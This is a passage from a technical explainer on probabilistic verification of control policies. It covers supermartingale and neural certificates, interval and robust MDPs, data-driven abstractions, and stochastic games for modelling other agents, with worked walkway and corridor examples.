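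Worst-case proofs fit the same scheme. Given an inductive invariant, let the score V be 0 inside it and 1 outside. No permitted step leads out of the invariant, so the score cannot rise, and the bound on the probability of failure is zero from any starting state inside. A supermartingale certificate generalises this by allowing scores between 0 and 1, for states from which failure is possible but not certain.

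### Certificates for a limited number of steps

On the original walkway, the robot eventually falls with probability 1, so every valid certificate has a score of at least 1 everywhere and gives no useful bound. For a run of n steps, we can let the expected score rise by up to β in each step. The average of Yₙ is then at most V(s₀) + nβ, which also bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state during the run. This proves the bound from Laurenti and Lahijanian that gave 1% for the walkway over 100 steps.

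The score may also depend on the number of steps left. The exact probabilities fₙ(s) from the model checker's calculation are such a certificate, because each one equals the average of the values one step later. With them, the bound for the walkway equals the exact probability, 0.98%. A certificate is a substitute for the exact probability that can be much simpler but must never be too low.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

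A robot that stands still may be certified as safe without ever reaching its goal. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces a certificate for reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The paper represents the certificate as a neural network and tests it on three reinforcement learning tasks with continuous states.

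Let ρ be the required probability of success. The score must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, which is 20 for 95% success. The score must also fall on average by at least some ε > 0 at each step until the run reaches the goal or a score of 1/(1 − ρ).

The score starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so it can keep falling by ε for at most 1/ε steps on average. The run therefore ends with probability 1, either at the goal or at a score of 1/(1 − ρ). By the casino argument, the score climbs that high with probability at most 1 − ρ, so the robot reaches its goal safely with probability at least ρ, without any fairness assumption.

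### Training and checking a neural certificate

For the robot on the platform, we could guess the formula for V. For a neural network policy with complicated dynamics, a computer has to search for one. Older methods use simple templates, such as linear functions or low-degree polynomials. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) shows with an example that a neural network can follow the true probability more closely than a linear function can, and that adding neurons tightens the bound.

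To find V, a learner trains it to satisfy the conditions on sampled states, and a verifier then checks the conditions on all states. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains again. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a version in which the verifier is an SMT solver. SMT solving is also used for worst-case verification, but here it proves an inequality about averages.

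Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a grid instead of a solver. They calculate the expected fall in the score at the centre of each cell and require a margin that is large enough for the rest of the cell. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If the constants are L_V for the score, L_f for the dynamics and L_π for the policy, the margin for a cell of size τ is

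τ · L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

With constants of 2, 1 and 1 and a cell size of 0.01, the expected fall must exceed 0.04. The expectation is also hard to compute exactly, so the method divides the noise into cells, multiplies each cell's probability by an upper bound on the score it can lead to, and adds the results. This works only if both the states and the noise are bounded, so Gaussian noise would have to be truncated first.

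### Steep scores and high probabilities

This method takes a lot of computation when the required probability is high. For 99.9999% success, the score has to rise from at most 1 in a starting state to at least 1,000,000 in an unsafe state. If the two states are one unit apart, L_V is at least 999,999, so the grid has to be extremely fine.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of the score. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the smallest possible slope is about 72,000 times lower. This suits problems like the platform example, where the score (1/9)ᵈ is steepest near the edge and almost flat far away, but its logarithm falls steadily by about 2.2 per metre.

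The drawback is that the condition on the average now concerns the exponential of the trained function, so a few outcomes with high scores count for more. Badings and colleagues report that the smaller range outweighs this in practice. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks and refine the grid only where smaller cells might make a violation disappear. Together, these changes let them verify success probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

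Žikelić and colleagues' method starts from a trained policy and adjusts both the policy network and the certificate network when the verifier finds a violation. The guarantee then applies to the adjusted policy. Anyone who wants to deploy the original policy must keep it fixed and train only the certificate, which the method also allows.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) argues for learning the policy and certificate together. Existing policies often fail to reach high success probabilities, and developers then retrain them and try again without knowing what to improve. The study deals with continuous-time systems. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) presented the first neural certificates of this kind, including examples with neural network controllers. Its verifier passes intervals through the certificate's network.

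### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces another function of the state, the value function. It gives the expected total of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the value function can be turned into a certificate for properties that hold with probability 1.

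Take the walkway with a calm step after every gust, where the lasso made the worst-case check of a return to the line fail. Let the robot earn 1 in every step once it is back on the line, stop the run's movement there, and set γ = 0.9. The value on the line is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The values at the other offsets follow from

v₁ = 0.9 · (0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · v₂)
v₂ = 0.9 · v₁

Subtracting each value from the maximum of 10 gives the score W:

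| Offset | Value | W | Expected W after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.98 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 8.08 | 1.92 | 1.02 |

W falls by almost 0.9 or more from each offset away from the line, so the robot returns with probability 1. Because of the discount, states from which the robot needs longer to return have lower values, so the value rises on average as the robot approaches its line.

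The theorem covers every LTL property and applies to continuous and infinite state spaces, but it requires a limit on the expected waiting time. Abate and colleagues give two designs for the reward. One requires the user to know which sets of states the policy can never leave, and the other requires only the specification.

The experiments used a small grid world in which the value function could be computed exactly and the probabilities confirmed with PRISM. In a large system, a neural network would only approximate the value function and might violate the conditions in some states, so a verifier would still have to check them in every state. The reward also has to match the property being verified, so a value function from ordinary training will not usually work.

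As Abate points out, certificates avoid the growth in the number of groups that limits abstractions, but someone has to find the certificate. If the search fails, the policy may be unsafe, the network for V may be too small, or the grid may be too coarse. For systems with whole-number states, Vinzent and colleagues' lower bounds can show that the policy is unsafe, because they come from real runs that fail.

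## What if the probabilities are wrong?

The main objection to probabilistic verification is that a computed risk is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. The sepsis model's probabilities are estimated from patient records, and the bridge model's deterioration rates are partly invented. Badings (2025) argues in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* that uncertainty about such probabilities is inevitable in complex systems and that many existing algorithms cannot handle it.

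Suppose the walkway's gust probability of 0.01 was estimated from 10 gusts in 1,000 recorded steps. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true probability were at the lower end, the chance of seeing 10 or more gusts would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The risk of a fall within 100 steps is about 0.2% at the lower end and 3.2% at the upper end. A fall needs two gusts, so the risk grows roughly with the square of the gust probability, and if the true probability is 1.8 times the estimate, the true risk is more than three times the computed one.

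### Gusts that cluster

This range still assumes that gusts are independent. Suppose instead that half of all gusts are followed by another in the next step, while gusts still occur in 1% of steps overall. The probability of a gust after a calm step is then only about 0.5%, but after a gust it is 50%, and the second gust knocks the robot over. The risk of a fall within 100 steps is about 22%, far above the range of 0.2% to 3.2%.

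A longer record would not correct this error. After a million steps, the interval for the gust rate would be very narrow, and the model would give a narrow range of risks close to 0.98%.

A modeller can detect the clustering from the order of the gusts, but not from their total alone. If 10 gusts are scattered at random over 1,000 steps, fewer than one record in ten contains two consecutive gusts. With the clustering above, about five of the ten gusts directly follow another.

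The walkway's four states are enough to represent such wind, because the robot is at offset 2 only directly after a gust. The model just needs one gust probability for offset 2 and another for offsets 0 and 1. If five of the ten gusts in the record directly followed another, the estimates are:

| Previous step | Gusts observed | Interval for the gust probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gust (offset 2) | 5 in 10 steps | 16% to 84% |
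| Calm (offset 0 or 1) | 5 in 990 steps | 0.14% to 1.3% |

Each interval has a confidence of 97.5%, so both are correct together with a confidence of at least 95%.

### Letting an adversary pick the probabilities

An interval MDP can use these intervals directly. Once a policy has fixed the actions, what remains is an interval Markov chain, and we can calculate its highest risk with a small change to the usual recursion:

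fₙ(s) = max Σ p(s′) · fₙ₋₁(s′)

The maximum is over all distributions p whose values lie within the intervals for state s and add up to 1. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest risk. If the model still has open actions, the policy picks an action before the adversary picks the probabilities.

On the walkway, a gust is always bad for the robot, so the adversary picks the upper end of both intervals. The risk within 100 steps is then about 66%, and with both lower ends it is about 2%. This range is wide because ten gusts are too few to estimate how often one follows another. But it contains the true risk of 22%, unlike the narrower range.

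With three or more next states, the adversary cannot simply take every upper end, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a fast way to find the worst distribution. It starts by giving every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then hands out the remaining probability, filling up the most dangerous state first, then the next most dangerous, until nothing is left. For example:

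| Risk from the next state | Allowed probability | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

The lower ends add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. The first state gets 0.15 and the second gets the remaining 0.20. The worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Assigning probability to the safest state first gives the best-case risk, 0.04.

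### A separate choice in every state

The recursion assumes that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. This assumption, called rectangularity, can make the result too pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects several states.

Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges, and the wind comes from the left with unknown probability q and otherwise from the right. On the first bridge, only wind from the left is dangerous, and it makes the robot fall with probability 0.1. On the second, only wind from the right is dangerous, with the same probability of a fall. Whatever q is, the total risk is at most 10%, because raising the chance of dangerous wind on one bridge lowers it on the other. An adversary that can choose q separately for each bridge sets q = 1 on the first and q = 0 on the second, which gives a computed risk of 19%.

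The assumption is so common because it is sufficient for solving the problem with a step-by-step recursion, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) explain in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out that linking the choices in different states makes the model less conservative but harder to solve. For discounted rewards, according to Suilen and colleagues, a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time when the choices are separate and the sets are convex, as intervals are. Evaluation is NP-hard when the choices can depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

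The adversary may have to pick the same probabilities each time the system returns to a state, or it may be free to change them. This doesn't affect the worst-case risk of ever reaching a bad state, provided the choice in one state doesn't limit the choices in others. It can affect the risk of reaching one before a deadline, because the worst choice may depend on how many steps are left.

If only one number is unknown, a parametric model avoids the pessimism because its probabilities are formulas that share this number. Storm can compute the result as a function of the unknown number. Volk and colleagues warn that this function is very large even for a version of Orchard with only 90 states, but Storm can check a range of values without calculating the function.

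Sometimes the modeller also knows how the unknown number varies. Suppose the gust probability on the walkway is 0.5% on nine days out of ten and 5.5% on the tenth, with independent gusts within each day. The average is still 1%, but the risk within 100 steps on a random day is 2.7%, because the risk on a windy day is about 25%. Badings develops methods for such cases that use sampled values of the unknown numbers and need no assumption about their distribution. In the simplest version, we set a risk limit, then calculate the risk for 299 randomly chosen days. If all 299 meet the limit, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of days do, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

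### Intervals in PRISM and Storm

PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of its manual, shows how to write an interval in place of a probability. For the walkway at offset 0, with the policy already fixed, the command is:

```
[] x=0 -> [0.987,0.9986]:(x'=0) + [0.0014,0.013]:(x'=2);
```

For an interval Markov chain, the queries Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the lowest and highest probability. A query on an interval MDP needs two min or max terms, the first for the policy and the second for the transition probabilities. Pmaxmin=? returns the highest probability that a policy can guarantee whatever values the transition probabilities take within their intervals, according to the manual's page on properties, also titled *Uncertain Models*.

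When PRISM combines separate parts of a model, it multiplies their probability intervals, which can give the wrong range if the parts aren't independent. For example, if a gust and a brake failure each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, PRISM gives both together a probability between 0.01 and 0.04. If a storm causes both, the true probability could be as high as 0.2.

Storm has a "robust" mode, which assumes the uncertain probabilities take the values worst for the policy, and a "cooperative" mode, which assumes the best values. Volk and colleagues replaced each die probability of 1/6 in Orchard with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best probability of winning changed from 0.631 to 0.4315 in robust mode and 0.7961 in cooperative mode. Changing each die probability by less than 3 percentage points can therefore lower the players' chance of winning by about 20 points. The robust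 figure may be too low for a real loaded die, though, because robust mode lets the die's bias change depending on which fruit is left.

Uncertainty can also change which policy is best. In PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone*, a drone flies across a grid where wind may push it into obstacles. A detour towards the right-hand edge avoids the obstacles, but the wind is less well known there. One exercise is to find the level of uncertainty at which the direct route becomes the better choice.

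### From exact probabilities to the worst case

The width of the intervals decides how much the adversary can do. If every interval is a single number, the adversary has no choice, and we have the ordinary Markov chain. If every possible transition has the interval [0, 1], the adversary can give probability 1 to whichever next state it likes. The recursion becomes

fₙ(s) = max fₙ₋₁(s′)

where the maximum is over all possible next states s′. Since f₀ is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, every later value is also 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when some path of at most n steps leads to a bad state, which is when bounded model checking returns SAT. The nondeterministic and the probabilistic treatment are therefore the two ends of one scale.

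For the walkway with the same interval in every state, the risk within 100 steps changes as follows:

| Allowed gust probability | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 0.0048 to 0.0183 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 60% |
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 100% |

A modeller can also mix intervals of different widths in one model, with exact probabilities for a well-measured sensor, narrow intervals for the wind and [0, 1] for a pedestrian. Intervals cover some correlation between steps, because the adversary can pick a new value at every step. In the third row, the gust probability may vary with the weather in any pattern, as long as it never exceeds 0.1. The clustered wind breaks this limit because its gust probability is 0.5 after a gust.

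### Why zero matters

Suppose a passer-by is blocking the robot's path and moves aside at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The robot eventually gets past with probability 1, after at most 1,000 steps on average. If the interval starts at 0 instead, the adversary can pick 0 every time, and the guaranteed probability of ever getting past falls from 1 to 0. With a deadline of 100 steps, the guaranteed probability falls only from 9.5% to 0.

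Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a positive lower limit on its probability. In a stable model, the adversary cannot remove any possible transition, so it cannot keep the system forever in a loop that has an exit. As with exact probabilities, a graph search can then determine whether the probability of reaching a goal is 0 or 1.

If some intervals include zero, the adversary can also decide which transitions exist. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* notes that the number of cases can then grow exponentially with the number of transitions. Methods for ordinary MDPs may also choose the wrong action. They often find the states from which success is certain, then maximise the probability of reaching them. In an example by Bahmani and colleagues, this selects an action that guarantees a success probability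 of only 1/3, when another guarantees 2/3. Their algorithms for stable models handled a drone model with up to 14.9 million transitions.

A common remedy is to require positive lower limits on the probabilities. The drone tutorial, for example, uses a minimum of 0.0001. But this is an assumption about the world, and data cannot confirm it for a transition that nobody has observed.

Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This holds only if the model leaves out every unobserved transition, which treats it as impossible. The TaxiNet model, for example, left out the transitions in which a left heading is reported as right. For a safety claim, including such transitions is more cautious, each with an interval from 0 to the highest rate the data allow. This makes the model unstable, but the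 recursion for a fixed number of steps works just as well with intervals that include zero.

### Learning the intervals from data

For a system with a finite number of states, learning an interval MDP takes three steps:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. Turn each count into a confidence interval.
3. Run the robust recursion on the result.

All the intervals have to be correct at the same time. If the whole model may be wrong with probability at most β and has m intervals, each interval is allowed to be wrong with probability at most β/m. By the union bound, the probability that any interval is wrong is then at most β. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument to cover every update of a model during training.

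Using many intervals widens each one only moderately. For a model with 35,000 transitions to have an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs an error probability of about 1.4 in a million. With plenty of data, this makes each interval about 2.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

Continuous states are harder, because the data never contain the same state twice. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) solves this without knowing the dynamics or the noise. It divides the states into regions and uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. If a recorded step went from x to y, the same action and noise would take a state at distance d from x to within L·d of y. Each recorded step therefore gives a small area containing the possible end points from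 every start in the region.

Suppose 1,000 steps start in one region. For 600 of them, the whole area lies inside a given target region, and for 700, at least part of it does. The first count sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit, so the interval is roughly 57% to 73% with ordinary 95% confidence limits. More data could narrow it no further than 60% to 70%, because the remaining width comes from the size of the areas. Nazeri and colleagues therefore also split the regions into smaller cells.

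The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, the policy satisfies its specification with probability at least ρ. Here ρ accounts for noise in future runs, and the confidence accounts for randomness in the collected data. If ρ = 99% and β = 5%, and 100 teams each collected their own data and applied the method, we should expect at most about five to get a policy that succeeds less than 99% of the time, and those teams couldn't tell from their data.

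The guarantee still assumes that the noise is independent from step to step and that the Lipschitz constant is not too small. If gusts cluster, the confidence of 1 − β no longer applies. The method also constructs its own policy, though the same counting could work for a trained policy if its actions change gradually with the state. It could not work for one that switches abruptly between actions.

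The number of intervals grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four variables and 20 ranges for each, a single action in a single region has 160,000 possible next regions, each with its own interval. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities for each variable separately, which needs only 80 intervals in this example. With fewer intervals, each can also use a larger share of the allowed error. In tests on five systems, including a pendulum and a four-dimensional robot, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with a standard interval MDP built from the same data, and the method used up to 23 times less memory. However, it assumes that the noise in one variable is independent of the noise in the others. A gust that pushes a robot sideways and slows it down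 at the same time could violate this assumption.

Separate probability intervals for each next region can also describe the dynamics too loosely, so *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) adds further constraints on the distributions. Until recently, users of such methods had to program much of them from scratch. *DARSY* (2026) presents a general tool for building these models from data and computing policies, and states that none existed before.

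### Disturbances outside the assumed set

Widening the probability intervals cannot add a transition that the model lacks. Worst-case models have the same weakness, because the solver checks only disturbances in the stated set. The proof for VerticalCAS assumed that the other aircraft flies level, so it gives no guarantee if that aircraft climbs.

A disturbance set based on recorded data can be too small, just as an estimated probability can be wrong. Suppose a modeller sets the maximum gust strength to the strongest gust in 1,000 recorded steps. If the wind keeps behaving as it did in the record, the strongest gust in the next 100 steps will exceed this maximum with probability 100/1,100, or about 9%. Over the next 1,000 steps, the probability is 50%.

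The modeller can instead choose a larger set in advance and check that the recorded data never leave it. The proof doesn't cover steps outside the set, so, as with truncated noise, the remaining risk is at most the probability of leaving it. To keep this risk below 1% over 100 steps, that probability must be at most 0.0001 per step. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent steps, with none outside the set. A physical limit, such as a motor's maximum force, can justify the set with far less data.

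The robot could also measure each gust and stop if one exceeds the assumed strength. This works only if stopping is safe and the first unexpected gust doesn't cause a failure. On the walkway, the robot has some time to react if the solver has proved its policy safe for gusts of strength up to 1. Under such gusts the robot never goes beyond offset 1, so its next correction brings it back to 0, and any single gust weaker than 3 leaves it upright.

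## How should other agents be modelled?

Unlike wind, other agents such as pedestrians, rival programs or other aircraft may react to a robot. When modelling them, we therefore have to consider their information and goals, as well as what they can do.

Suppose the robot meets a passer-by in a narrow corridor. Each of them picks the left or right side, as seen by the robot, and they collide if they pick the same side. There are four common ways to model the passer-by:

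| Model of the other agent | What the modeller must know | What the result guarantees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any allowed move | The set of possible moves | Safety against every agent that stays within the set | The set is so large that no policy is safe, or it leaves out a real move |
| Moves from a measured distribution | How often the agent makes each move in each situation | The risk, as long as the frequencies stay the same | The agent changes its behaviour, or the recorded agents weren't typical |
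| A known trained policy | The other policy itself | The risk for this exact combination of policies | Someone retrains or replaces the other policy |
| A strategic player with its own goal | Its possible moves, its goal and what it can observe | If its goal is to make the robot fail, a probability of success that holds whatever it does; otherwise, a prediction | The goal is wrong, or the agent doesn't pursue it consistently |

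The collision risk can range from 0 to 100% depending on how the other agent is modelled. Suppose the robot always goes right, and recordings show that 70% of people keep left. If the other agent follows these frequencies, the robot collides in 30% of meetings. If the other agent is a robot that always goes left, the risk is zero. If the other agent may make any move, the solver returns SAT, meaning that a collision is possible. A strategic player trying to cause a collision can do so every time.

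### What the other agent can see

Now suppose the robot's policy goes left or right with equal probability, and an opponent tries to collide with it by choosing the same side. Whatever its strategy, the opponent succeeds half the time if it moves without seeing the robot's choice, but it can succeed every time if it sees the choice first. If the policy prefers one side, the probability of a collision also depends on whether the opponent knows this. The table gives the probability in each case.

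| What the opponent knows | Policy goes left 50% of the time | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it picks a side at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The policy, but not the current choice | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| The current choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the policy is deterministic, so seeing its choice gives the opponent no extra advantage.

An SMT query hides these differences if both moves are free variables. Suppose r is the robot's side, o is the opponent's, and the query requires r = o. The solver picks both values together, so it can always find a match, as if the opponent saw the robot's choice. It would also find ten matches in ten meetings. An opponent who sees every choice can match all ten, but one who moves blindly does so with a probability of only 1/1,024.

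Some solvers accept the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", whose order can express the order of the moves. The formula "for every r there is an o with r = o" is true, so an opponent who sees the choice can force a collision. The formula "there is an o such that r = o for every r" is false because no single side matches both choices, so an opponent who cannot see the choice cannot force a collision. Neither formula gives the collision probability of 1/2.

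The order of events has the same effect in a probabilistic model, as in the earlier example of two coins. The highest probability of a collision is 1 if the model draws the robot's side before the opponent chooses, and 1/2 if the opponent chooses first. When it is unclear how much a real opponent can see, assuming that it sees the robot's side before choosing may overestimate the risk but cannot underestimate it.

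Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, modelled two investors who earn less if they cash in their shares in the same month, and calculated how much the first gains by hiding its decision from the second. If they decide in turn, the second investor can copy the first's timing, and the first investor's best plan over three months guarantees an expected profit of 3.75. If they decide at the same time, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33 by investing in the first month with a probability of about 0.49 and usually waiting no longer than the second month. With a single investor, hiding the decision from the market brought no gain, because the market already had enough information to determine the best time to invest.

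### What a player can guarantee

In a stochastic game, players choose actions and the next state is then drawn at random. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes the highest probability of success that a player can guarantee whatever its opponents do.

To turn the corridor into such a game, suppose that the robot passes if the two pick different sides. If they pick the same side, they collide with probability 0.2, and otherwise they stop and try again. Let v be the probability of eventually passing without a collision that the robot can guarantee. Each pair of moves then has the following probability of success:

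| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0.8v | 1 |
| Robot goes right | 1 | 0.8v |

If the robot always picked the same side, the opponent could match it every time. The robot does best by picking each side with probability 1/2, which gives the same result against either move:

v = (0.8v + 1)/2

The solution is v = 5/6, or about 83%. If the opponent sees the robot's choice, the opponent can always match it, so v = 0.8v and therefore v = 0.

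For games with simultaneous moves, PRISM-games solves a table like this in every state. It uses linear programming to find the action probabilities that make the player's worst result as good as possible. The values in the table depend on the values of the next states, so the tool repeats the calculation, as in value iteration. In the corridor, the results start from 0 and rise through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78 towards 5/6. If the players take turns, the tool only has to take a maximum or a minimum in each state, over the actions of the player whose turn it is.

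The 83% guarantee is for the best possible strategy. To check a trained policy, we fix its action probabilities, leaving an MDP in which only the opponent chooses. Suppose the trained policy goes left with probability 0.6. The worst-case opponent always goes left too, so v = 0.6 · 0.8v + 0.4, which gives about 77%. Better training could therefore raise the guarantee by about 6 percentage points.

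Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, apply a similar method to an attacker who alters what the policy observes. For each state, they collect every action the policy could pick under a permitted alteration, and the model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities in the resulting MDP. In a five-state example, the policy never reaches a certain state if it observes its position correctly, but an attacker who can shift the observed position by 1 can make it reach that state with probability 1.

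Games take more computation to verify than Markov chains. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), PRISM-games constructs the whole game before analysing it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved games with over 3 million states in under two hours, but the players in the largest ones rarely had a choice. When players had choices in almost every state, the limit was hundreds of thousands of states.

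### When the other agent is not an enemy

Most other agents also want to avoid a collision. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared hostile and cooperative behaviour in a model of two robots that must swap opposite corners of a grid. Obstacles divert a move into a neighbouring direction with probability 0.25. If the second robot tries to stop the first, the first can still reach its goal safely with a probability of about 0.91 on a 5 × 5 grid and 0.96 on a 20 × 20 grid. If each robot is only trying to reach its own goal safely, both can do so with probability 1.

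The cooperative result is a Nash equilibrium, so neither robot can do better by changing its strategy alone. Unlike the hostile result, it holds only if the other robot follows its equilibrium strategy. The corridor has two equilibria without collisions. In one, the robot goes left and the pedestrian goes right, and in the other they swap sides. If the robot follows the first and the pedestrian follows the second, both go left and may collide. PRISM-games selects equilibria with the highest total benefit, but these two have the same total, and a pedestrian wouldn't know which one the tool had picked.

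The 83% guarantee doesn't depend on the passer-by's goal, so it also covers people who are distracted or confused, as long as they don't react to the robot's current choice. But a strategy designed against an enemy can be unnecessarily cautious around people who would cooperate.

### Several trained policies together

If every agent follows a known trained policy, no choices remain, and the game becomes a Markov chain. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses COOL-MC and Storm to check such chains for turn-based games. In each state, the builder runs the network of the agent whose turn it is. Gross designed the method for large games with several agents, to which earlier approaches do not scale. As with the bridge policy, the chain can be far smaller than the full model.

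*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to cooperating agents that act at the same time and may each see only part of the state. For every state, the tool gives each network its own observation and combines the chosen actions into one joint action. In one test environment, each policy controls a machine in a factory. Machine breakdowns may delay operations in 10% of cases, and a run ends if two machines work on the same job at once.

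The method can also include an attack on the agents' observations and a denoiser, a network that tries to undo the attack. But each chain represents only one method of attack, so a team that passes the check may still fail under another. The result also applies only to that exact team. If a developer retrains one agent, the developer has to build the chain again because the team may reach new states.

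### Agents with memory

Agents that see only part of the state often use recurrent networks, which summarise the observations so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The same observation can then lead to different actions, depending on earlier observations. A worst-case check that allows every hidden state within some range may find a counterexample that no real sequence of observations could produce.

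Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how often a policy makes a mistake across the hidden states that can really occur. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps:

1. Record the hidden states that occur in each state of the environment during training.
2. Use these records to train a classifier that recognises which hidden states are possible.
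3. For the state to be checked, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of them and count the undesired actions.

In a small navigation task, the policy picked an undesired action in 1.42% of the hidden states that the classifier accepted. A much slower exact calculation gave 1.44%. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the random hidden states could never occur.

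They also tested pairs of agents that have to push a box together. Each agent should push whenever both are in front of the box. The table gives the results at 99% confidence.

| Grid | Estimated rate of violations | Margin of error in percentage points | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 2.9% |
| 20 × 20 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 3.9% |

These rates are for a single decision, so the risk over a whole run could be much higher. They also weight every accepted hidden state equally, whether it is common or extremely rare in practice. The result also depends on how well the training runs covered the possible histories, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge.

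The method checks each agent in a team separately and reports the highest mistake rate. The probability that at least one agent makes a mistake can be higher. If ten agents each independently make a mistake in 1.7% of cases, at least one does so in 15.8% of cases. Separate checks can also miss failures that no agent causes alone, such as two robots that each see an empty doorway and enter it at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues list it as an open question when separate checks are enough to show that a team is safe.

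### Are worst-case opponents too pessimistic?

A common objection to worst-case opponents is that they make ordinary driving and flying look impossible to do safely. On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the line too late for any policy to avoid it. The proof for VerticalCAS avoided this problem by assuming that the intruder flies level.

A modeller can restrict the other agent to moves that physics and traffic rules allow. Suppose two cars drive at 30 metres per second, and the one behind needs a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of

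30 + 30²/(2 · 6) − 30²/(2 · 8) ≈ 49 metres

If the car ahead could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would have to be 105 metres. Assuming a limit on braking makes the proof more useful, but the proof then doesn't cover the case where the car ahead hits a wall.

Measured frequencies make such limits unnecessary, and they give little weight to absurd behaviour. But they reflect how people behaved towards the drivers they met at the time, and people adapt. Pedestrians may rarely step in front of cars today because they can't be sure that the driver will stop. If they learn that an automated car always stops, they may do it more often. The developers of a rival program could also train it against the new policy. Probability intervals allow for some of this change, but only if the new probabilities stay inside them.

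Adaptation can also make a policy safer. In the corridor, people who learn that the robot always goes right will probably keep left, which would lower the risk below the measured 30%. Someone who wants to block the robot can raise the risk to 100%. For the policy that picks sides at random, the risk is 50% no matter how people adapt, unless they can see its choice in time. The gap between a policy's measured and worst-case risks therefore shows how much its safety depends on other agents behaving as they did in the recordings.

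If a modeller can put an upper bound on the share of hostile agents, they can combine the risk from hostile agents with the risk from ordinary ones. Suppose at most 1% of drivers are hostile and always cause a collision, while the measured risk with other drivers is 0.1% per encounter. The overall risk is then at most 1.1% per encounter. Most of this comes from the assumed share of hostile drivers, so a better estimate of that share would improve the result more than further recordings of ordinary traffic.
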